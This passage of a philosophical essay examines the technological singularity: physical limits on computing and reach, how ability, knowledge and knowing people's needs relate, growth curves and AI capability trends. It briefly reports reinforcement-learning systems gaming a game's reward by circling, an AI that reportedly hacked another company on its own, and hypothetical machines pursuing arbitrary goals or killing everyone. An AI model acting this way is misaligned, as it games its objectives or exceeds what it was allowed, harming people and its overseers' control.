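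The observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light-years, so the affectable part makes up (16.5/46)³ of its volume, or a little under 5%. More than 95% of the galaxies that astronomers could in principle see are therefore already out of reach. *A Map of the Universe* (2003) similarly estimated that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ of the 6 × 10²² stars in the observable universe, or about 3%.

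The affectable universe also shrinks by about one light-year in radius for every year people wait. That removes one part in 5.5 billion of its volume. If it contains about 20 billion galaxies, as Ord estimates, three or four become unreachable each year.

Within this region, distance may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization already spread among the stars could fairly easily launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe. Heyl calculates in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* that travellers who kept accelerating could almost reach the most distant accessible galaxies in about a hundred years of their own lives, because time passes more slowly on a fast spacecraft, while billions of years would pass on Earth.

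However, the settlers could not all remain part of one machine. If they travel at nearly the speed of light, a signal they send home after covering half of their total range can only just reach Earth, and signals from further away never arrive. Signals can therefore reach Earth from only the inner half of the radius, which contains (½)³, or one eighth, of the volume. At 26% of light speed, the settlers reach far less of the universe, but they can still send signals home from half of what they reach.

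Bringing the matter back is harder still. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates how much would be left if a civilization used part of the matter in the reachable volume as fuel to collect the rest. A simple calculation gives 35%, but accounting for the expansion of space during the settlers' outward journey lowers this to 7.7%. If nobody collects the matter, each group of galaxies held together by gravity will end up isolated. Our own group will be completely separate from its neighbours in about 100 billion years.

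These figures make it harder to say what "everything possible" means. Physics allows somebody to build a hospital in a galaxy 30 billion light-years away, but only if they are already near it. If "everything" includes that hospital, no technology that starts on Earth can do everything. If it includes only what technology starting on Earth can do, the definition becomes more like calling McEar omnipotent because he can scratch his ear, the only thing he is able to do. It still has more content than that, because the affectable universe is enormous and physicists can work out its size independently of what anyone has built. But it makes the singularity depend on where and when a civilization begins.

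### Do such high ceilings matter?

Most of these limits hardly matter for the relative version of the ability reading, because people have to obey the same laws. A human brain runs at about 10 watts and, by Takahashi's estimate, does roughly 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A one-gigawatt data centre that was only as efficient as a brain could do the work of 100 million brains, and brains show that physics allows this efficiency. In the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimates that a one-kilogram computer could have 10¹⁶ times the power of all human brains together. Even if he is too optimistic by a factor of a trillion, the computer would still have ten thousand times their combined power.

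This evidence concerns computing, though, and other technologies have much less room to improve. Light would take about 19 milliseconds to travel from London to New York straight over the surface, and a signal in the fastest cables already takes only about 30, so no machine will ever make that connection twice as fast. The steam engine at 66% is another example. A machine a trillion times better than people at calculation might be only slightly better than today's engineers at turning heat into electricity. Experiments and construction also take time, which extra computing power doesn't necessarily shorten.

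### If known physics is incomplete

Physicists have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and they don't know what dark energy, their name for the cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is made of or how it works. Some of the limits may therefore be higher or lower than current physics implies.

Limits calculated from known physics have been wrong before. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably not been shining on the Earth for as long as 100 million years, because no source of energy he knew of could have kept it hot. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. It runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody in 1862 could have known about, but which still obeys the conservation of energy.

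New physics can also tighten limits. Until astronomers discovered in 1998 that the universe's expansion was speeding up, they had no strong reason to think that any galaxy was permanently out of reach. According to Heyl, the maximum reachable distance depends on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density. If dark energy never changes, *w* is −1. If *w* were −1/3 or higher, there would be no maximum distance. In 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is getting weaker, though the evidence wasn't strong enough to count as a discovery. If it weakens enough, galaxies that now seem unreachable may turn out to be reachable. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* considers it unlikely that a civilization could bring about such a change itself.

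Vinding replies that even if physics has hidden potential, people would eventually discover it and use it up, so there would still be limits, only further away. He considers the claim that there are no fundamental limits at all to be stronger and less well supported. He is right that every limit could move without disappearing, but he presumes that people would exhaust any hidden potential, and nobody has evidence about undiscovered physics.

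Kurzweil writes that the singularity doesn't bring infinite computing, memory or anything else. He puts the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, though some theories might raise this to 10¹²⁰. But he adds that if a future civilization could create other universes and spread into them, its intelligence could eventually exceed "any specific finite level".

He calls this speculative, and his only argument that it can be done is that a vast intelligence would probably find a way if there is one. It might also be of little use here. In a model that Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven published in 1990, a universe created in a laboratory would look from outside like a small black hole and then separate from ours. If the model is correct, computers in the new universe could never send answers back to the ill man's doctors.

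Even if they could, exceeding every finite level would not mean being able to do everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an agent who can move a feather into any of infinitely many positions but can't move a boulder. Kurzweil's civilization could do far more than this agent, but even if its computing power grew forever, it could not write a program that solves the halting problem or make it so that the man had never been ill.

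## What reaching one threshold would imply for the other two

Answering a question is a task, so the halting problem limits what technology can do as well as what it can know. A machine that could do literally everything could make itself know everything. It would then know what the ill man needs, provided there is a fact about that. In the absolute versions, being able to do everything therefore seems to imply knowing everything, which in turn seems to imply knowing what people need.

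### From ability to knowledge

A machine that can learn everything may not have done so yet. Some philosophers of religion have argued that power and knowledge are more closely connected than this. In *Divine Omnipotence and Divine Omniscience*, Johnson (2007) replied to Michael Martin's claim that God can't be both all-powerful and all-knowing. Johnson argued that a God who is necessarily all-knowing is more powerful than one who merely happens to be, and that being all-powerful entails being all-knowing. This may apply to a God who has always had both attributes, but a machine that was only just switched on might not have had time to learn everything.

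A machine that could do everything could make itself know every truth. A proof that no machine can know every truth would therefore also prove that no machine can do everything.

This argument fails once "everything" means "everything possible". The machine then only has to be able to find out any truth it could possibly find out. If knowing every truth is impossible, the machine doesn't have to be able to do it, just as it doesn't have to be able to draw a round square.

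Whether ability requires knowledge also depends on what counts as ability. In Wolpert's terms, a device semi-controls a quantity if, for each possible value of the quantity, some setup of the device forces the quantity to take that value. Full control requires the device to give the right answer about the quantity at the same time. Every limit on what a device can infer therefore also limits what it can fully control.

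In the example of the nurse who brings soup only if the screen shows "no", someone who can set the screen to either word can use the machine to decide whether the man gets soup. The machine therefore semi-controls whether he gets it, but can't fully control it, because whatever the screen shows about the soup is wrong. Wolpert thinks that forcing an outcome without knowing it falls short of what people mean by control. But the machine still meets the ability reading, which requires only that it can get the man his soup.

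### How much knowledge ability requires

Long tasks require a lot of knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents in a simple world with finitely many states and fixed rules. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how such an agent pursues different goals can work out how likely each action is to have each result.

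The proof has the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, suppose the agent must bet on whether a treatment will cure at least 70 of the next 100 patients or fewer. If the agent is competent, its choice reveals which result is more likely. Repeating the bet with a threshold of 60 or 65 cures narrows down how often the treatment works.

If the true probability is *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))), where *n* is the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and δ is its maximum failure rate. For a treatment that works half the time and an agent with a failure rate of at most 10%, the estimate is off by at most 7.5 percentage points at 101 steps and 0.75 points at 10,001 steps. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the estimate is off by at most about 2.2 points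 at 10,001 steps.

The agent can still be ignorant of many things. For a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000, the permitted error at 101 steps is almost five times the true probability, so the agent could act as if the side effect never happened. It may also not know what causes what. If a fever and a rash appear in the same step, an agent could pursue every such goal as well as possible without knowing which causes the other. An agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action doesn't need to have learned any of these probabilities.

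The original theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their world, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. But according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, so a machine could cure the man without knowing how many hairs he has.

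### From knowledge to needs

If the man needs a new liver, a machine that knows every truth knows that he does. If there is no fact about whether he needs one, the machine isn't missing a truth, as with the students' two bets.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an all-knowing God would also grasp every conscious being's experience from the inside, with something like perfect empathy. A machine without feelings might know every fact about the man's pain without grasping it this way. But the needs reading requires only that the machine know he needs pain relief, which a nurse can know without having had his disease.

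The implication is weaker if "everything" means "everything that it is possible to know". The man's behaviour doesn't reveal what he wants without further assumptions, so he might have needs that no machine could discover. The encyclopedia cites a definition from Bruce Langtry, on which a being is all-knowing if no defect in its cognitive capacities prevents it from knowing any truth. A machine could meet this definition and still not know whether the man needs six months in hospital or three at home, if no available evidence settled the question.

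A proof that some truths are unknowable doesn't imply that any needs are unknowable. Turing's proof, for example, concerns questions about programs, and a machine could know all of everyone's needs without being able to answer all of those questions.

### Knowledge without the means to act

Knowing everything doesn't imply being able to do everything. Suppose a sealed computer whose only output is a screen can predict the future perfectly, and it predicts that a river will flood a town on 10 May. People who read the screen can leave, but there may be no way for them or the computer to stop the flood.

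Knowing what people need implies even less about reaching the other two thresholds. A doctor may know that a patient needs a liver when no hospital has one, and she can know this without being able to predict a flood.

Total knowledge doesn't by itself rule out total ability, because a machine that knows something will happen may still be able to prevent it. Suppose it knows on 1 April that a river will flood. Thomas Aquinas drew the relevant distinction: it is necessary that *if* the machine knows the river will flood, the river will flood, but it doesn't follow that the flood itself is necessary. Perhaps the machine could build a dam but won't. If it were going to build one, it would have known on 1 April that the river wouldn't flood.

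Nelson Pike gave a more difficult version in 1965. He argued that nobody can now change what God believed eighty years ago, so nobody can avoid doing what God then believed they would do. Philosophers still disagree about this argument, but it requires a knower who could not possibly have been mistaken. A machine might be right about everything even though it could have been wrong.

### Why the relative versions could come in any order

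A machine that can do everything can find out what people need, but a machine that can do more than people can might not be able to. It could overtake people in one respect and remain behind them in another.

Ability could come first if robots built and grew more than all people together while people still did the research and planning. Knowledge could come first if a machine answered more scientific questions than all people together but had no robots to carry out its ideas. An understanding of needs could come first if an assistant lived with the man's family for years and came to know what was good for him better than he did, even if it knew less medicine than his doctors and couldn't lift a cup.

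Evidence from 2026 already shows uneven progress. An AI model apparently solved many mathematical problems that no human had solved, but people's own earlier survey answers still predicted their later answers better than digital twins did.

The three thresholds could be reached in any order unless relative ability means being better than people at *every* task, the strictest comparison. Answering scientific questions and working out what someone needs are both tasks, so a machine that met this standard would also be ahead of people in knowledge and in understanding needs. It could then reach the ability threshold at the same time as the other two or after them, but not before.

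### Knowing a need and acting on it

A machine that knows the man needs a liver may do nothing about it. Bostrom (2012) gave the general reason in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

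In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine's only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If this machine knew what the man needed, it would use that knowledge only to help with the counting, perhaps by persuading him to lend it a computer. Bostrom says "almost any" because a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

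The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anybody to act without a desire. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough desire could override them. *General purpose intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

Current training methods provide some evidence too. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that in reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to maximize it. Some systems have become very good at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles instead of playing it as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system with much broader abilities.

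The mathematician Olle Häggström raised an objection that combines three claims: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), it is possible to know them, and nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it (the strong form of moral internalism). If all three are true, a machine that knew everything would know what it ought to do and would be motivated to do it.

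Many specialists accept parts of this argument. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer may hold both views.

Bostrom replies that a highly intelligent machine might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts. This protects his thesis, but it doesn't apply to a machine that knows *everything*, because such a machine would know the moral facts too.

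Dung goes further, replying that a professor of moral philosophy might answer every moral question correctly and not care about any of the answers. Internalists don't usually deny that such people are possible, but say they aren't making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

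An internalist could answer that this machine doesn't really know that killing is wrong, and so doesn't know everything. If moral knowledge requires genuine moral judgement, Häggström's argument shows that an all-knowing machine would have some motivation to act morally. But the knowledge reading requires only that the machine reliably gives the right answer, and an indifferent machine could do that.

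Even a machine that always did what it ought to might not meet the man's need. His need for a liver doesn't imply that the machine ought to give him a particular one, because another patient may have a stronger claim to it.

### Any wish and all wishes

A machine that could do everything possible could grow a liver for each patient. If one patient's daughter wanted him at home at noon on 10 May and his brother wanted him in hospital then, the machine could grant either wish but not both. It would still be able to do everything possible, because a person can't be in two places at once.

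A machine that can grant any single wish may still be unable to bring about one outcome that fulfils every wish, even if no two wishes conflict. If three runners each want to finish in the top two, for example, the machine could satisfy any two of them but not all three. Positional goods create the same problem on a larger scale.

Similarly, two truths can each be knowable even if nobody could know both, according to an argument discussed in *The Poss-Ability Principle, G-cases, and Fitch Propositions*. In the example of the hairs on the man's head, somebody could have found out that the number was even, and somebody else could know that nobody ever did, but nobody could know both.

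Yampolskiy claims that separate simulated universes would be better for every possible agent except those who want others' wishes to be less satisfied. But the daughter and the brother may wish each other no harm and still want the same man in different places.

When wishes conflict, a machine that can grant any of them has to choose based on its own goals or a rule that somebody gives it. Neither its power nor its knowledge of what everyone wants determines which wish it should grant.

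| If technology… | does it follow that it… | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| can literally do everything | can make itself know everything? | Holds |
| can do everything possible | can make itself know everything? | Fails, if knowing everything is impossible |
| knows everything | knows what people need? | Conditional on needs being facts |
| can do everything possible | can find out what people need? | Conditional on needs being discoverable |
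| knows everything | can do everything? | Fails |
| knows what people need | knows everything or can do everything? | Fails |
| knows what people need | acts on it? | Fails |
| can grant any one wish | can grant all wishes together? | Conditional on the wishes being compatible |
| can do more than people | knows more than people, and knows their needs better? | Conditional on being better at every task |

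## What measured growth says about reaching any threshold

Even if reaching one threshold would bring another with it, technology still has to reach the first. Forecasters usually estimate when that might happen by measuring how fast something has grown and extending the curve, so the forecast depends on which kind of curve they choose.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of an economy that grows by 3% a year and doubles about every 23 years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. At either rate, intelligence would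 be finite on every future date.

Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes one year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. All the doublings together take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so the quantity passes every finite level before two years are over. Intelligence grows similarly in one of Bostrom's models. According to Thorstad, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

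Growth can follow such a curve, a hyperbola, when two things speed each other up. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, gives an example with two equations. Let N be the number of people and F their knowledge, including technology and infrastructure. Knowledge helps people survive, and people add to knowledge:

- dN/dt = *a* × N × F
- dF/dt = *b* × N × F

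The hyperbola follows in five steps.

1. The right-hand sides differ only in the constants *a* and *b*. So whenever N rises by 1, F rises by *b*/*a*.
2. As both grow, their starting values matter less and less, and F gets close to (*b*/*a*) × N.
3. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = *b* × N².
4. The rate of change of 1/N is −(dN/dt)/N², which is −*b*. So 1/N falls by the same *amount* every year.
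5. Anything that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero. If the population starts at N₀, 1/N reaches zero after 1/(*b*N₀) years, and N is then infinite.

Under exponential growth, 1/N falls by the same percentage every year, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. The next table compares two populations that both start at 1 and initially grow by 1% a year.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
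|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | infinite |

For the first few decades, an observer with rough data could hardly tell them apart.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* applies the same mathematics to machines that do their own engineering. If their ability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*ⁿ, it becomes infinite at a finite date whenever *n* is greater than 1. The paper's example assumes that people start out 100 times as intelligent as machines, whose ability doubles every 18 months. The machines catch up in ten years, and their ability becomes infinite about two years later. But if their percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of their ability, that ability outpaces any exponential without ever becoming infinite, so machines can keep speeding up their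 own improvement without a finite-time singularity.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to the human population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. *Doomsday* suggested that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and grow faster.

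They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the best fit:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / *T*^0.99

*T* is the number of years left until 2026.87, when the formula gives an infinite population. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko says the choice of day was a joke. The fit had an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way.

On this curve the population doubles in about half the remaining time. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its formula gives 0.50.) The curve's typical error over almost two thousand years was about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues joked that people would not starve but "be squeezed to death", and proposed holding the population steady by cutting families to just over two children.

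They also ran the formula backwards, and it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. So a curve can fit two thousand years of data and still be badly wrong outside that period.

### Why the population left the curve

| Year | Von Foerster's curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
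| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

Sources give different dates for the departure from the curve. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that population growth was fastest in the early 1960s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence from the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates it from about 1993. A Canadian Mathematical Society abstract (2010) says that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994.

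The curve required growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell, dropping below the required rate during the 1970s. But the population was by then well above the curve, and the curve didn't catch up until the early 1990s. So for two decades after growth stopped accelerating, anyone looking only at total population would have thought the forecast was doing well.

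Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) points out that the population had been growing because better medicine, hygiene and food production let more children survive, not because parents chose to have more. Once most children survived, parents had fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. In the two equations, knowledge always increases population growth. After the 1960s, knowledge kept growing but increasingly helped people have smaller families, so half of the feedback loop failed.

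Even without this change, the formula couldn't have held until the date when it predicts an infinite population. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from an approximation that works only while the population has a small effect on its own growth rate. Near the predicted date, that effect is large.

Yakovenko refitted the world population curve with data up to 2023 and found that a hyperbola fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000. That hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion that year instead, and then decline. The United Nations, according to Origo, expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. Although population records go back centuries, these two forecasts of when growth will end are more than fifty years apart.

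### What the AI measures show

The records for AI are much shorter. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | METR's horizon | Epoch's index |
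|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

Progress has sped up on both measures. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

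Hyperbolic growth requires progress to *keep* speeding up, and the evidence for that is weak. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, though for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024. One change of pace followed by steady growth looks more like a switch from one exponential to another than like doubling times that keep halving.

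The measures also have faults. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so its chart can no longer show whether the best models are improving faster. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The GPT-5 figure in the table predates that correction. Epoch's index has no natural unit, so a straight line on it could correspond to exponential growth in some other measure of ability.

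*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a deliberately absurd blog post from 2026, shows how easily a curve can produce a date. It fits hyperbolas to five series related to AI, including test scores and the price of computing. For four of them, a straight line fits at least as well, so the best-fitting date is the latest one the program tries. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI curves towards a particular date, in 2034. The post concludes that people's excitement about AI is accelerating while the machines improve steadily.

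Even perfect versions of these measures would only compare machines with people. METR measures a model's horizon in hours of human work. A model with an infinite horizon could complete half of the tasks that a skilled person could finish given unlimited time. It would fail at the other half, and it might still be unable to do anything beyond human ability. A horizon of sixteen hours therefore isn't a measurable fraction of the way to doing everything. Neither measure tests whether a machine knows what the ill man needs.

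### Diminishing returns

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. From 1971 to 2014, the progress that companies got from a given amount of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because they spent much more on research.

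Diminishing returns don't necessarily prevent an explosion, because machines that do research would add to the supply of researchers. Suppose machines do all the research, and the amount they do in a year doubles whenever their ability does. If each doubling of ability takes *r* times as much research as the one before, it takes *r*/2 times as long.

| Research needed for each new doubling | Time for each new doubling | Result |
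|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 0.75 times the last | Infinite after four times the first doubling time |
| 2 times the last | The same | Exponential growth |
| 3 times the last | 1.5 times the last | Growth keeps slowing down |

The dispute is about how quickly research gets harder, compared with how quickly machines get better at it. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks more intelligent designers would build proportionately more intelligent machines. His example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and produced the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, and that many people at least as intelligent as Turing designed nothing comparable.

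Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields. Whether a gain is linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are designed so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and it's unclear which of the two counts as growth in intelligence.

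### What even a very intelligent machine must wait for

Thorstad's other main objection is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If a machine speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Suppose the ill man's new drug needs four years of design and six years of trials. Even if a machine designed it instantly, he would still wait six years for the trials.

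Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects much more from AI than Thorstad does, but his 2024 essay, also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists similar obstacles:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, so experiments on them take time.
- **Missing data.** Physicists can't choose between some theories without results that only a larger particle accelerator could provide.
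- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, a vastly better computer may see only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws require clinical trials, and patients can refuse a treatment that works.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence lets a signal travel faster than light.

Amodei thinks machines would find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing experiments that need fewer animals, but never around all of them. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That tenfold increase in speed would be extraordinary, but still finite.

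Figures from his own company, Anthropic, show how bottlenecks affect the feedback loop that matters most, in which AI improves AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the figure is right and represents a share of the time the work takes, completing that 26% instantly would make the whole process only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the share were 90%, the limit would be ten times. A rising share could therefore produce little acceleration for years and then a lot, so the steady trends of 2026 are only weak evidence against a later explosion.

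### When does an S-curve bend?

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that nothing natural grows exponentially for long. A new product, for instance, spreads slowly at first because few people have it, then quickly, then slowly again because few people are left to buy it. The result is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, M:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here *t*₀ is the halfway date and α determines how steeply the curve rises. Early on, the curve is nearly exponential. An exponential is about 1% higher than the curve at 1% of the ceiling and 15% higher at 13% of the ceiling, which Modis considers a clear difference. He concluded that once a growing quantity starts to have a serious effect on society, it can grow by at most about another factor of 14.

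The physical limits on energy and computing support Modis in principle, since no physical quantity can keep doubling forever, but the ceiling is hard to find in advance. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before it levelled off. He took Intel's Poulson chip, which had 3.1 billion, as a sign that the slowdown had begun. By 2022, according to Thorstad, the best circuits had 114 billion, nearly 37 times as many, though this compares different manufacturers and kinds of chip. Modis also wrote that the rush to the internet had ended, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would reach a ceiling of 33% of people within about ten years. About two thirds of the world's population now use the internet.

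Von Foerster's curve fitted his data well, but the acceleration he extended was about to stop. Modis's curve also fitted well, but the growth he said was ending was about to continue. Even growth that follows an S-curve could reach every relative threshold if the curve's ceiling is far above human ability.

### Always near

The writer Kevin Kelly made a different objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium. On an ordinary chart, an exponential seems to shoot up at the right-hand edge. But if you extend the chart by ten years, the steep part moves ten years to the right, and the part that used to look steep looks flat. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing such a chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen.

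In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that his metaphor had always referred to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but high enough to make it difficult to see past, and not to a point of infinity. This answers the charge that he confused an exponential with a hyperbola, but it doesn't give a date, because how far ahead people can see depends on them as well as on the growth curve.

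Kelly's argument doesn't apply to a hyperbola, which does have a special date, or to a threshold set in advance, such as beating every human doctor. In a later exchange with a reader, Kelly agreed that smooth growth can lead to a sudden change in how everything is organized, and that such a change could come "any day now". Water, for example, warms steadily but boils at a particular temperature. The curve of its rising temperature doesn't show where that point is, so finding it requires knowing something about water.

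### Has it begun?

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman told the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had discussed this moment over lunch without taking it seriously. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that he spoke days after his company's AI had hacked another company on its own.

Altman gave no definition, but his other remarks suggest that he sees the singularity as a period of rapid progress towards superintelligence, which people can be in before machines have overtaken them. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he said that AI has advanced along an exponential curve and that no single moment was the tipping point. He had already written in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past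 the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, also takes him to mean a gradual change, unlike the sudden break of science fiction.

Many journalists defined the singularity differently. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* describes it as the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and improves at a rate that people struggle to predict or control. But Mint also reports Altman's forecast that AI will surpass people in most fields by 2030, which suggests that the singularity, by that definition, hasn't happened yet.

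Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, the Sydney professors who deny that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale, rejected Altman's claim in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They attribute to Vinge a definition that requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves repeatedly. They argue that today's models do neither. A model's internal settings are fixed once its training ends, so the model that broke into the other company learned nothing from doing so. Making a better model takes another training run, which people start.

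This definition is stricter than Vinge's, which didn't require machines to improve themselves. The point about fixed settings is also weaker than it seems, because in Good's intelligence explosion a machine designs a better successor, which it could do without changing itself. The professors' stronger evidence is that people still start and direct the work.

| Who | What "singularity" means to them | Has it begun? |
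|---|---|---|
| Altman | A period of rapid progress towards superintelligence | Yes |
| Mint | AI overtakes people and improves in ways they struggle to predict or control | Gives no verdict |
| Riemer and Peter | Machines exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves | No |

Other executives were no more precise. Demis Hassabis had placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity, and he predicted that AI could have a hundred times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation. Altman and the Sydney professors could agree on every measurement of AI and still give opposite answers, because Altman is describing how fast machines are improving, while the professors are asking whether machines have surpassed people and can improve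 without human help.
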